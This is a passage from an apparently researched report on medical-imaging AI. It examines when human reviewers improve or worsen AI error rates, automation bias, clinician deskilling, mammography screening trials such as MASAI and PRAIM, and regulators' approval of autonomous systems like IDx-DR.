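If the software misses one case, showing that its miss rate is below 1% takes 473 cases instead of 299, drawn from 473,000 fractures. Even very good software could easily miss one. With a true miss rate of one in 500, it would have a 45% chance of at least one miss in 300 cases.

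Hospitals can find examples of the rare type by pooling their images and searching old reports, without running the software on every fracture. That works only if somebody recorded the type, and the Adelaide team didn't label deformed bones. There are also many types to check. *CXR-LT 2024*, an account of the previous competition, cites an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings. Testing 300 examples of each would require more than 1.35 million examples.

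A collection like that would be expensive to build, but testers could then run each new version of a system on the same images at little extra cost. They would still need to add new images whenever hospitals changed their scanners.

Most radiologists couldn't pass this test either, because they wouldn't see 300 examples of such a rare fracture in a career. The reason to trust them with rare fractures is their general knowledge of anatomy.

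### New failures after an update

Updates can also introduce errors. In the Norwegian comparison, the new version raised 58 of the cancers found at screening to the top score, but 11 others fell below it. Three of those 11 had looked at least moderately suspicious to both radiologists. Retraining can change how a network responds to any image, though Larsen and colleagues found these losses surprising. A hospital that has learned where one version tends to fail can't assume the next will fail in the same places.

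Better models will probably keep reducing misses where the sign is in the image and developers have plenty of examples. Neither they nor a doctor who has only the mammogram will find a cancer that left no trace on it. A doctor has more to offer when the diagnosis depends on something outside the image, or when the image shows something so rare that developers have too few examples to train or test the software properly.

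## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

A reviewer can correct an AI system's mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. An accurate system gives far more right answers than wrong ones, so reviewers who overturn even a small share of the right ones can introduce more errors than they fix.

### The break-even point

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and *s* the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one. The errors left after review are the wrong outputs that the reviewer let through plus the right ones that the reviewer spoiled:

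error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

If all errors count equally, review helps only when ec is greater than (1 − e)s.

The Adelaide hip-fracture system was wrong on 2.5% of the hips in its test. Suppose a system with that error rate reads 4,000 X-rays, and a reviewer corrects half of its mistakes:

| | s = 1% | s = 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's errors before review | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 50 | 50 |
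| Right answers the reviewer overturns | 39 | 78 |
| Errors after review | 89 | 128 |

Review helps slightly in the first case and does harm in the second. It breaks even when *s* is about 1.3%, meaning the reviewer wrongly changes one right answer in 78. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.5% and the reviewer still corrected half of its mistakes, review would break even at about one in 400. As the AI improves, the reviewer has to wrongly change fewer right answers to avoid making the results worse.

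### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Counting errors equally makes little sense in cancer screening, where a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary recall. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the AI found 72 of 80 cancers and raised 496 false alarms. It cleared 9,432 women, eight of whom had cancer.

Suppose a radiologist reviews only the women the AI cleared, finds four of the eight cancers it missed, and wrongly recalls 1% of the healthy women. That adds 94 false alarms, so total errors rise by 90. The review is still worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 24 times as bad as a false alarm. If the radiologist wrongly recalls 2%, the threshold rises to about 47 times.

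In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) apply the same trade-off to a single patient. A doctor should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should recall any woman whose chance of cancer is above 4%.

Review can also make results worse, depending on how errors are weighted. Suppose the radiologist looks only at the women the AI flagged, and correctly dismisses 248 of the 496 false alarms but also dismisses four of the 72 cancers. That is a large gain if errors count equally, but a loss if a missed cancer is more than 62 times as bad as a false alarm. If missed cancers are the main concern, a programme might therefore let a single radiologist add a recall but not cancel one.

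### What happens when the AI is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious the breast looks. They were shown a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

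| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column measures *c*, and the share of wrong answers after a right suggestion measures *s*. For the very experienced radiologists, *s* was about 18%. At these rates, they would have made errors on about 29% of the 40 mammograms, compared with 30% for the suggestions alone. The inexperienced radiologists would have raised the error rate to about 38%.

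These numbers probably make review look worse than it is. An answer counted as correct only if the radiologist chose the exact category, though some neighbouring categories lead to the same care. For example, categories 1 and 2 both send a woman back to routine screening. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The results also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done on the same 12 mammograms without any suggestion.

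In a smaller study that Sánchez describes, ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If this held in practice, a hospital that estimated the value of review from unaided readings would expect readers to catch nearly twice as many of these cancers as they actually would. But the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test, and ten readers are too few to give a reliable figure.

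False alarms can mislead reviewers too. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the results are stronger evidence that false alarms mislead inexperienced readers than that they don't affect very experienced ones.

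A reviewer can also read the image correctly and still follow the AI's bad advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, published in October 2026, tested trainee radiologists on simulated breast cases. When an image came with a wrong risk estimate, trainees who had assigned the correct BI-RADS category changed the patient's management to match the estimate in 19.4% of cases. A hospital would miss these errors if it checked only how its reviewers classified the images.

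Doctors also follow bad advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Following wrong advice can also be reasonable. If a system is right 97.5% of the time and its errors look like its correct answers, a doctor who trusts it will repeat nearly all its errors. Telling doctors to be more sceptical could raise *c*, but it would probably raise *s* as well. To improve review, doctors have to get better at recognising which outputs are wrong.

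### Some radiologists gain and others lose

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) measured how much AI help changed the performance of 140 individual radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. The researchers scored each estimate by its distance from the reference standard, on a scale of 0 to 100. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With AI, one radiologist improved by 1.4 points and another got worse by 1.3.

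Even after a statistical adjustment to reduce the effect of chance, the half of the radiologists who gained most improved by an average of 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by an average of 0.36. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Experience gave some protection in the two automation bias experiments, but that was in cases where the AI was wrong, while Yu and colleagues averaged over all of its predictions, so the findings may not conflict.

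Weaker radiologists didn't reliably gain more from the software, either. They appear to when researchers measure skill and improvement on the same cases, because someone who did badly partly through bad luck will tend to do better the second time anyway. The pattern disappeared when Yu and colleagues used separate cases for the two measurements. They conclude that a hospital may have to test each radiologist with the software before deciding who should use it.

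The size of the AI's error mattered more. The radiologists' error fell by an average of 0.7 points when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the reference standard, but rose by 16.8 when the prediction was off by more than 80. Errors that large were rare, occurring in 371 assessments, compared with 176,130 in the most accurate group.

Agarwal and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, studied 227 radiologists in what appears to be an extended version of the same experiment. Their AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet giving them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

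Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes behind this result. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a doctor starts at even odds, sees a faint shadow, and now considers disease four times as likely as not. The AI detects the same shadow and also gives odds of four to one. If the doctor treats the two estimates as independent, the odds become 16 to one, or a 94% chance of disease. But if the AI has added no new information, the chance is still 80%.

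This study has weaknesses. The reference standard was the combined opinion of five chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. The AI model dated from 2019, so a current one might help more. In randomised screening trials, AI support has increased cancer detection, which shows that the combination of human and AI can work well in that setting.

### Disagreements in a working hospital

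Researchers can measure *c* and *s* in experiments because they know the right answers. A hospital can easily count how often its doctors overrule the software, but it has much more trouble finding out whether the doctor or the software was right.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows the introduction of a system that detects blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. The system moved suspicious scans to the top of the queue and showed the radiologist an orange alert. Radiologists agreed with 84% of its positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positives in the first year and 12% by the second.

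The fall could mean that the radiologists learned when the system was reliable, or that they stopped checking it as carefully, and the researchers can't tell which. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. Radiologists who opened few of the alerts and those who opened many both rejected about 19%, while a group in between rejected 9%. The researchers suggest that the first group ignored the alerts and the second examined them closely. If so, a hospital can't judge the quality of its review from the override rate alone.

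When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. In 31%, the radiologist again saw a clot that the AI didn't flag. When a radiologist had rejected an AI alert, both found a clot on the next scan in 31% of cases. Some of those patients may have had a clot on the first scan that the radiologist wrongly dismissed.

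These results don't show who was right the first time, because a clot can dissolve with treatment or a new one can form before a second scan. Few patients had a second scan and, judging by the percentages, these two groups contained only about 48 and 26 people. Mortality didn't change after the hospitals introduced the system, but it is too crude a measure to show whether a few more or fewer clots went undetected.

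### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

A reviewer who relies on AI for years might get worse at finding what the AI misses. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video. Quality is measured by the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. By the later period, the same doctors were using it for some patients. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, according to Zhou's (2025) summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers said the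 fall ["points to a genuine change in behavior"](#), The Hospitalist reports.

Several objections make it hard to interpret this as lost skill:

- The patients may have differed. Zhou notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether chance alone decided who was examined without AI after the software arrived. The later group did include more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but that should have raised the detection rate.
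- The doctors may have hurried. The study didn't report how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, as Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months.
- The missing adenomas may not have been the dangerous ones. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

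van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer another interpretation. Once a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and put their attention elsewhere. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own study as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

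A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
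| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly from before AI to after. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The trials also differed in that the Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Both results could be correct if doctors become less vigilant while they have the software and recover after they stop using it.

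The Polish situation is more relevant to human review, because a doctor who checks an AI system every day has no recovery period. But the direct evidence comes from doctors examining patients without AI, so it doesn't show how well they would catch the AI's mistakes.

### Should the better reader work alone?

Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out who should read each chest X-ray, given the radiologists' accuracy and the cost of their time. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. Many more would have gone to a radiologist with AI help if the radiologists had correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement.

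In a fact-checking experiment described in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best arrangement automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the rest to people. Showing those people the AI's prediction added almost nothing, and people made less effort when the AI was confident. The cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar also favour dividing the work between AI and people in radiology, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

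The argument for keeping a human reviewer is that doctors have information the software lacks, such as a patient's report of a lump. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists did better when they had the patient's history, but no better when they had the AI's help. This advantage could shrink if developers trained the software on medical records, but Agarwal and colleagues say that logistical problems and privacy law make such data hard to obtain.

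Doctors may also catch the AI's strangest errors, such as the badly displaced fracture that the Adelaide system missed. They might catch nearly all of these, even if they catch few of the subtle ones. The experiments on automation bias don't test this, because Dratsch and colleagues invented the wrong suggestions, and an average over many ordinary errors is little evidence of how often doctors would catch a rare, blatant one.

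The two arguments are partly about different jobs for the doctor. A doctor who reads every X-ray and replaces the AI's answer with their own brings the error rate back up to a doctor's level, but one who overrules the AI only when it is plainly wrong does much less damage. If this second doctor corrects ten of the AI's 100 errors in 4,000 X-rays and overturns one in 1,000 of its right answers, 94 errors remain. That is a small improvement, but the ten corrected errors may be the ones most likely to cause serious harm.

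Someone still has to look at all 4,000 X-rays, and it is hard to stay alert for an error that may turn up only two or three times a year.

Automating only the cases where the AI is confident would save that work, but it depends on the AI's confidence meaning the same thing in every hospital. At Stanford, the Adelaide system gave some fractures scores close to zero. A rule that automated the cases with the lowest scores could have sent some of those patients home without a doctor seeing their X-rays. The evidence for letting AI work alone is therefore strongest where a hospital has checked the scores against its own patients' outcomes.

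### Making reviewers better at it

A common proposal is for doctors to record their own reading before they see the AI's. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial read each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them. Since all the radiologists using AI followed this order, the trial can't show whether the order helped. Agarwal and colleagues also had some radiologists assess each case unaided before seeing the AI's prediction. They found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses, though they hadn't set out to test it as a remedy.

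If the software stores the doctor's first and final answers, reading first also lets the hospital see every time a doctor changed their mind and later check whether the change was right. But it takes more time, and a doctor can still abandon a correct first answer.

Another proposal is to show how confident the AI is. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiments did see probabilities, and large AI errors still misled them. Uncertain predictions made their diagnoses worse, so it might be better to hide those predictions than to label them as uncertain. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping a doctor tell right outputs from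 wrong ones.

Accountability could also discourage doctors from correcting the AI. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London told the Science Media Centre that a doctor might consider it safer to agree with the AI than to have to defend overruling it. Training does not guarantee that doctors will catch mistakes either. In a trial that Sánchez describes, wrong advice from a language model made physicians' reasoning less accurate, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

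Moehring suggested a different approach in an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy. Developers could train AI to focus on information the doctor isn't already using. Its predictions would then add something new, and doctors would be less wrong to treat them as independent evidence.

A hospital could also test its reviewers by planting known errors among their ordinary cases. Airport security does something similar when software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. The hospital's software would show a past case with a known diagnosis and a deliberately wrong AI result, and reveal the test before anyone acted on it. Planting errors is much quicker than waiting for real ones. With an AI that is wrong 2.5% of the time, a reviewer would have to read about 1,600 real cases to see 40 errors, and someone would have to establish the correct diagnosis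 in each case. If the reviewer caught 20 of 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for *c* would run from about 35% to 65%.

The experiments on automation bias used the same technique, so it works as a measurement. They don't show that regular testing makes reviewers more alert, and planting too many errors could make reviewers distrust a good system. A fair test would also need cases where the AI was right, because *s* matters as much as *c* and is harder to measure. If a reviewer overturned ten of 1,000 right answers, the confidence interval for *s* would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With an AI error rate of 2.5% and a *c* of 50%, a reviewer in that range could be either reducing or increasing the total number of errors.

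## What have trials shown about sharing the reading between AI and radiologists?

Trials in working screening programmes measure how well radiologists and AI perform together on ordinary patients, with real recalls and biopsies, which the experiments on automation bias do not. The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual double reading.

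### How MASAI divided the work

Women at four sites in southwest Sweden joined between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, the second radiologist could see what the first had decided. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what happened in the AI group:

1. Transpara scored each examination. Its ten-point scale was meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% got a 10.
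2. Examinations with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologist read the images without the marks first.
4. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
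5. Radiologists made every recall decision, and could take difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the AI's scores, hoping that a high score would make them more willing to recall a woman and a low score would make them less willing.

The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

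### Three analyses of one trial

| Published | Women analysed | Measure, per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 80,020 | Cancers found at screening | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 105,915 | Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 2026 | 105,915 | Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The 2023 analysis was a safety check, because most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The team could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to 3 per 1,000. Detection was well above that, but the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, so the team could conclude only that detection hadn't dropped.

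Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, then analysed the whole trial. Radiologists with AI found 338 cancers and those without it found 262, a 29% increase with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 51%. False alarms barely differed, at 772 and 765. The AI group needed 61,248 readings and the control group 109,692, a 44% reduction, mainly because more than nine in ten examinations had one reader instead of two. (The team counted readings and didn't measure the time saved.)

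Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, which may never cause harm.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome that the trial was designed to measure. Over two years of follow-up, the AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93, so the rate was 12% lower in the AI group.

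### What non-inferiority establishes

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". That was true of the women in the trial, but the difference could easily be due to chance. At the control group's rate, 100,000 women would have 176 interval cancers. The best estimate with AI is 155, with a 95% confidence interval of about 114 to 208, so the true effect could be anything from a large fall to a moderate rise.

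MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, partly because the AI would reduce radiologists' workload. That meant up to 211 interval cancers per 100,000 women instead of 176. The upper end of the confidence interval was 208, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly, and would have failed with a 15% margin.

The result is good evidence that this way of using AI doesn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It doesn't show that the two methods are equal, or that AI prevents interval cancers. Deciding whether 44% less reading justifies a possible 18% increase in these cancers requires a judgement that statistics alone can't provide.

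### More cancers found, but few fewer missed

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group, with interval cancers counted as misses.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest are probably cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed until a later screen, or that would never have caused trouble. Earlier detection may save lives, and it raises the measured sensitivity. Diagnosing harmless cancers, known as overdiagnosis, raises it too but leads to needless treatment.

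Much of the increase consists of small invasive cancers, which suggests that some of it is useful early detection. But Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses had overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an endpoint, so the effect on either is unknown.

The trial also took place at one reading centre with fairly experienced radiologists, one make of scanner and a low recall rate, so other programmes may get different results.

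### What did the radiologists add?

MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it measured the effect of adding AI. Measuring what the radiologists added to the AI would have required a third group of women whose mammograms only the AI read.

In the 2023 analysis, 36 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group were on examinations with scores below 10. If the software had cleared every such examination without a human reading, those 36 cancers would have been missed at that screen. Thirty of them were on examinations with a score of 8 or 9, so the software's marks may have helped the radiologist find them. The other six were among 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, so radiologists read about 5,000 of these for each cancer found.

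The radiologists also prevented many false alarms. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have called back 7.2% of the women, but the radiologists recalled only 2.2%, including some with lower scores. Of the 490 women the software flagged as the riskiest, they recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Hernström and colleagues see a similar result in the full trial as a sign of how important the radiologist's final decision is. But women who weren't recalled didn't have further tests at the time, so these figures don't show how many of the rejected flags were right.

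None of this shows how the AI would have done alone, because a system working alone could use a different threshold.

### Comparing combinations of readers

ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women at one Stockholm hospital, comes closer to the missing comparison (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit each read every mammogram without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her case with the AI's output in front of them and decided whether to recall her. Since every mammogram had all three readings, the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

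A German screening unit did much the same with Transpara and 15,356 women. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, treated the software as a third reader, added to the usual two radiologists. Here are the cancers found in both studies:

| Who read the mammogram first | Dembrower and colleagues | Lehnen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
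| Two radiologists | 250 | 105 |
| AI alone | 246 | 102 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | about 110 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 115 |

In Stockholm, the AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, within the 15% margin set for non-inferiority. Adding one radiologist to the AI raised the total by 15 cancers, and adding a second raised it by another eight. Together, that was 23 more cancers than the AI found alone, or about one for every 2,400 women screened. In Germany, the two radiologists added 13, or one for every 1,200 women.

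"AI alone" is a slightly misleading name, because radiologists still decided whom to recall. In the German study, the AI flagged 1,223 women, or 8% of the total, and the radiologists recalled 424 of them. The comparison therefore tests a programme in which radiologists check only the mammograms that the AI flags.

Both studies count only cancers that at least one reader flagged, so the table omits any that all three readers missed. ScreenTrustCAD also couldn't compare interval cancers between the combinations, because every woman had the same three readings (Diagnostic Imaging, 2023).

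The AI third reader in Germany found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, but it also sent 861 more cases to the radiologists' meeting and led to 149 more recalls. That is about 14 extra false alarms for each extra cancer. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that recalled women in Stockholm were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had.

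The German study also suggests that the AI and the radiologists miss different kinds of cancer. Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI found were invasive cancers of a type that tends to grow slowly. Four of the 13 that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the receptors targeted by several common treatments. The study had only 12 triple-negative cancers, too few to show that the AI is worse at finding them. In MASAI, radiologists with AI found 16 triple-negative cancers, compared with six for those without it.

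The Stockholm hospital has used an AI-supported radiologist to assess its screening mammograms since June 2023, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use the AI

The largest of these studies, PRAIM, analysed routine screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and each could use either ordinary viewing software or a certified AI product called Vara.

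Vara puts a "normal" tag on the examinations it rates least suspicious, which were 57% of the total. It also has a safety net for the 1.5% it rates most suspicious. If the radiologist clears one of these, a warning then appears that shows the suspicious area, and the radiologist can change the decision or reject the warning.

The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used Vara. The radiologists chose the software for each examination, so the women were not randomly assigned to the groups. Some radiologists chose after seeing the AI's tag. They read the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara and switched to their ordinary software for the rest, partly because Vara at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once, and partly because notes made in different programs were hard to display together when colleagues met to discuss a case.

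As a result, the control group got more of the suspicious examinations. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan. They instead weighted the data so that the two groups matched on which radiologists had read the examinations and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The weighting made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
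| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rate was non-inferior. Before adjustment, the AI group's recall rate was 16% higher, so the non-inferiority result depends on the weighting used in the adjustment being right.

The researchers checked their analysis by running it on a placebo, where the true effect should be zero. They got 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several percentage points is still possible. If radiologists switched software because of something they saw in an image, the weighting might not fully correct for it. Vara employees also co-wrote the paper. The higher detection rate is still believable, mostly because MASAI, a randomized trial, found an increase too.

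The safety net seems to account for much of the gain. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say all 204 would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some.

The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings. Nobody will know how many of those rejections were mistakes until the researchers have followed the women for two or three years. The same follow-up should show whether interval cancers fell.

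### Letting the score decide who looks

Under selective review, the software's score decides which cases people examine. MASAI used a mild form, in which the score decided between one radiologist and two. A stronger form leaves some cases to the software alone. Vara is built around a rule of this kind, called decision referral:

1. The software scores each examination from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks, using earlier mammograms if there are any. One model, tuned to miss few cancers, looks for normal examinations. Another, tuned to raise few false alarms, looks for highly suspicious ones.
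2. The developers set a threshold for each model using past German screening data, so that about 60% of examinations count as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious.
3. If the software is confident either way, it gives its answer.
4. If it isn't confident, it gives no answer, and the radiologist decides without its help.

In PRAIM, radiologists read every examination, including those tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI group, the amount of reading would have fallen by 57% and the recall rate would have been 15% lower than in the control group. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher with full reading.

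The loss was small because the radiologists found few cancers in these examinations. In the AI group, they read 154,891 of them, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about 94 false alarms for each cancer. On those numbers, even a programme that considers a missed cancer 90 times as bad as a false alarm would do slightly better to skip the reading.

But the calculation counts only detected cancers, and the tag may have led radiologists to look less carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or warning. Among examinations tagged as normal, radiologists diagnosed 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. Automation bias could explain that gap, but so could radiologists switching to their ordinary software when they noticed something suspicious. Chance may also have played a part,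 since there were only 20 of these cancers in the AI group and 25 in the control group.

A more basic weakness of all deferral rules is that they never send a human the cases the AI gets wrong with high confidence, such as the fractures at Stanford that scored close to zero. In the German third-reader study, one of the two radiologists found a triple-negative cancer that had a Transpara score of 2 out of 10. With a threshold low enough to send that woman's examination to a radiologist, radiologists would have to read about 90% of all examinations, so the rule would save them little work.

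A hospital would also struggle to notice these errors. Radiologists could check a random sample of the examinations that the software clears, but the sample would have to be large. Across both groups in PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 examinations tagged as normal, or one in about 5,800. A hospital that checked 1,000 such examinations a month would expect to find one cancer roughly every six months.

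MASAI's rule reduces this risk because at least one radiologist reads every mammogram. The radiologist may still miss a cancer, especially when the screen shows a low score. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Italian guideline panel also suggests letting AI choose between single and double reading.

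## When has a system been allowed to report results that no human has read?

Regulators have authorised a few autonomous systems to give at least some patients results without a clinician interpreting the same images. Medicine already had automatic devices such as insulin pumps, but those follow fairly simple rules written in advance, as *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* points out. An AI system applies patterns it learned from data, so its failures are harder to predict.

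The main cases are IDx-DR for diabetic eye disease, ChestLink for chest X-rays and Vara for mammograms. In all three, only negative results can skip a specialist's review. If the software detects disease or gives an uncertain result, a specialist still examines the patient or reads the images.

### Diabetic eye disease

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to the agency's announcement, reprinted in R&D World's *FDA Permits Marketing of Artificial Intelligence-Based Device* (2018). Someone in a primary care clinic takes two photographs of the back of each eye and sends them to the company's server. The software returns one of three results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, screen again in 12 months, or image quality insufficient. It recommends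 a referral when it detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy.

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. IDx-DR's maker enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The people taking the photographs had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training. A professional photographer then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes with a different camera, along with scans of retinal thickness. Three expert readers graded those images, and their majority verdict was the reference standard.

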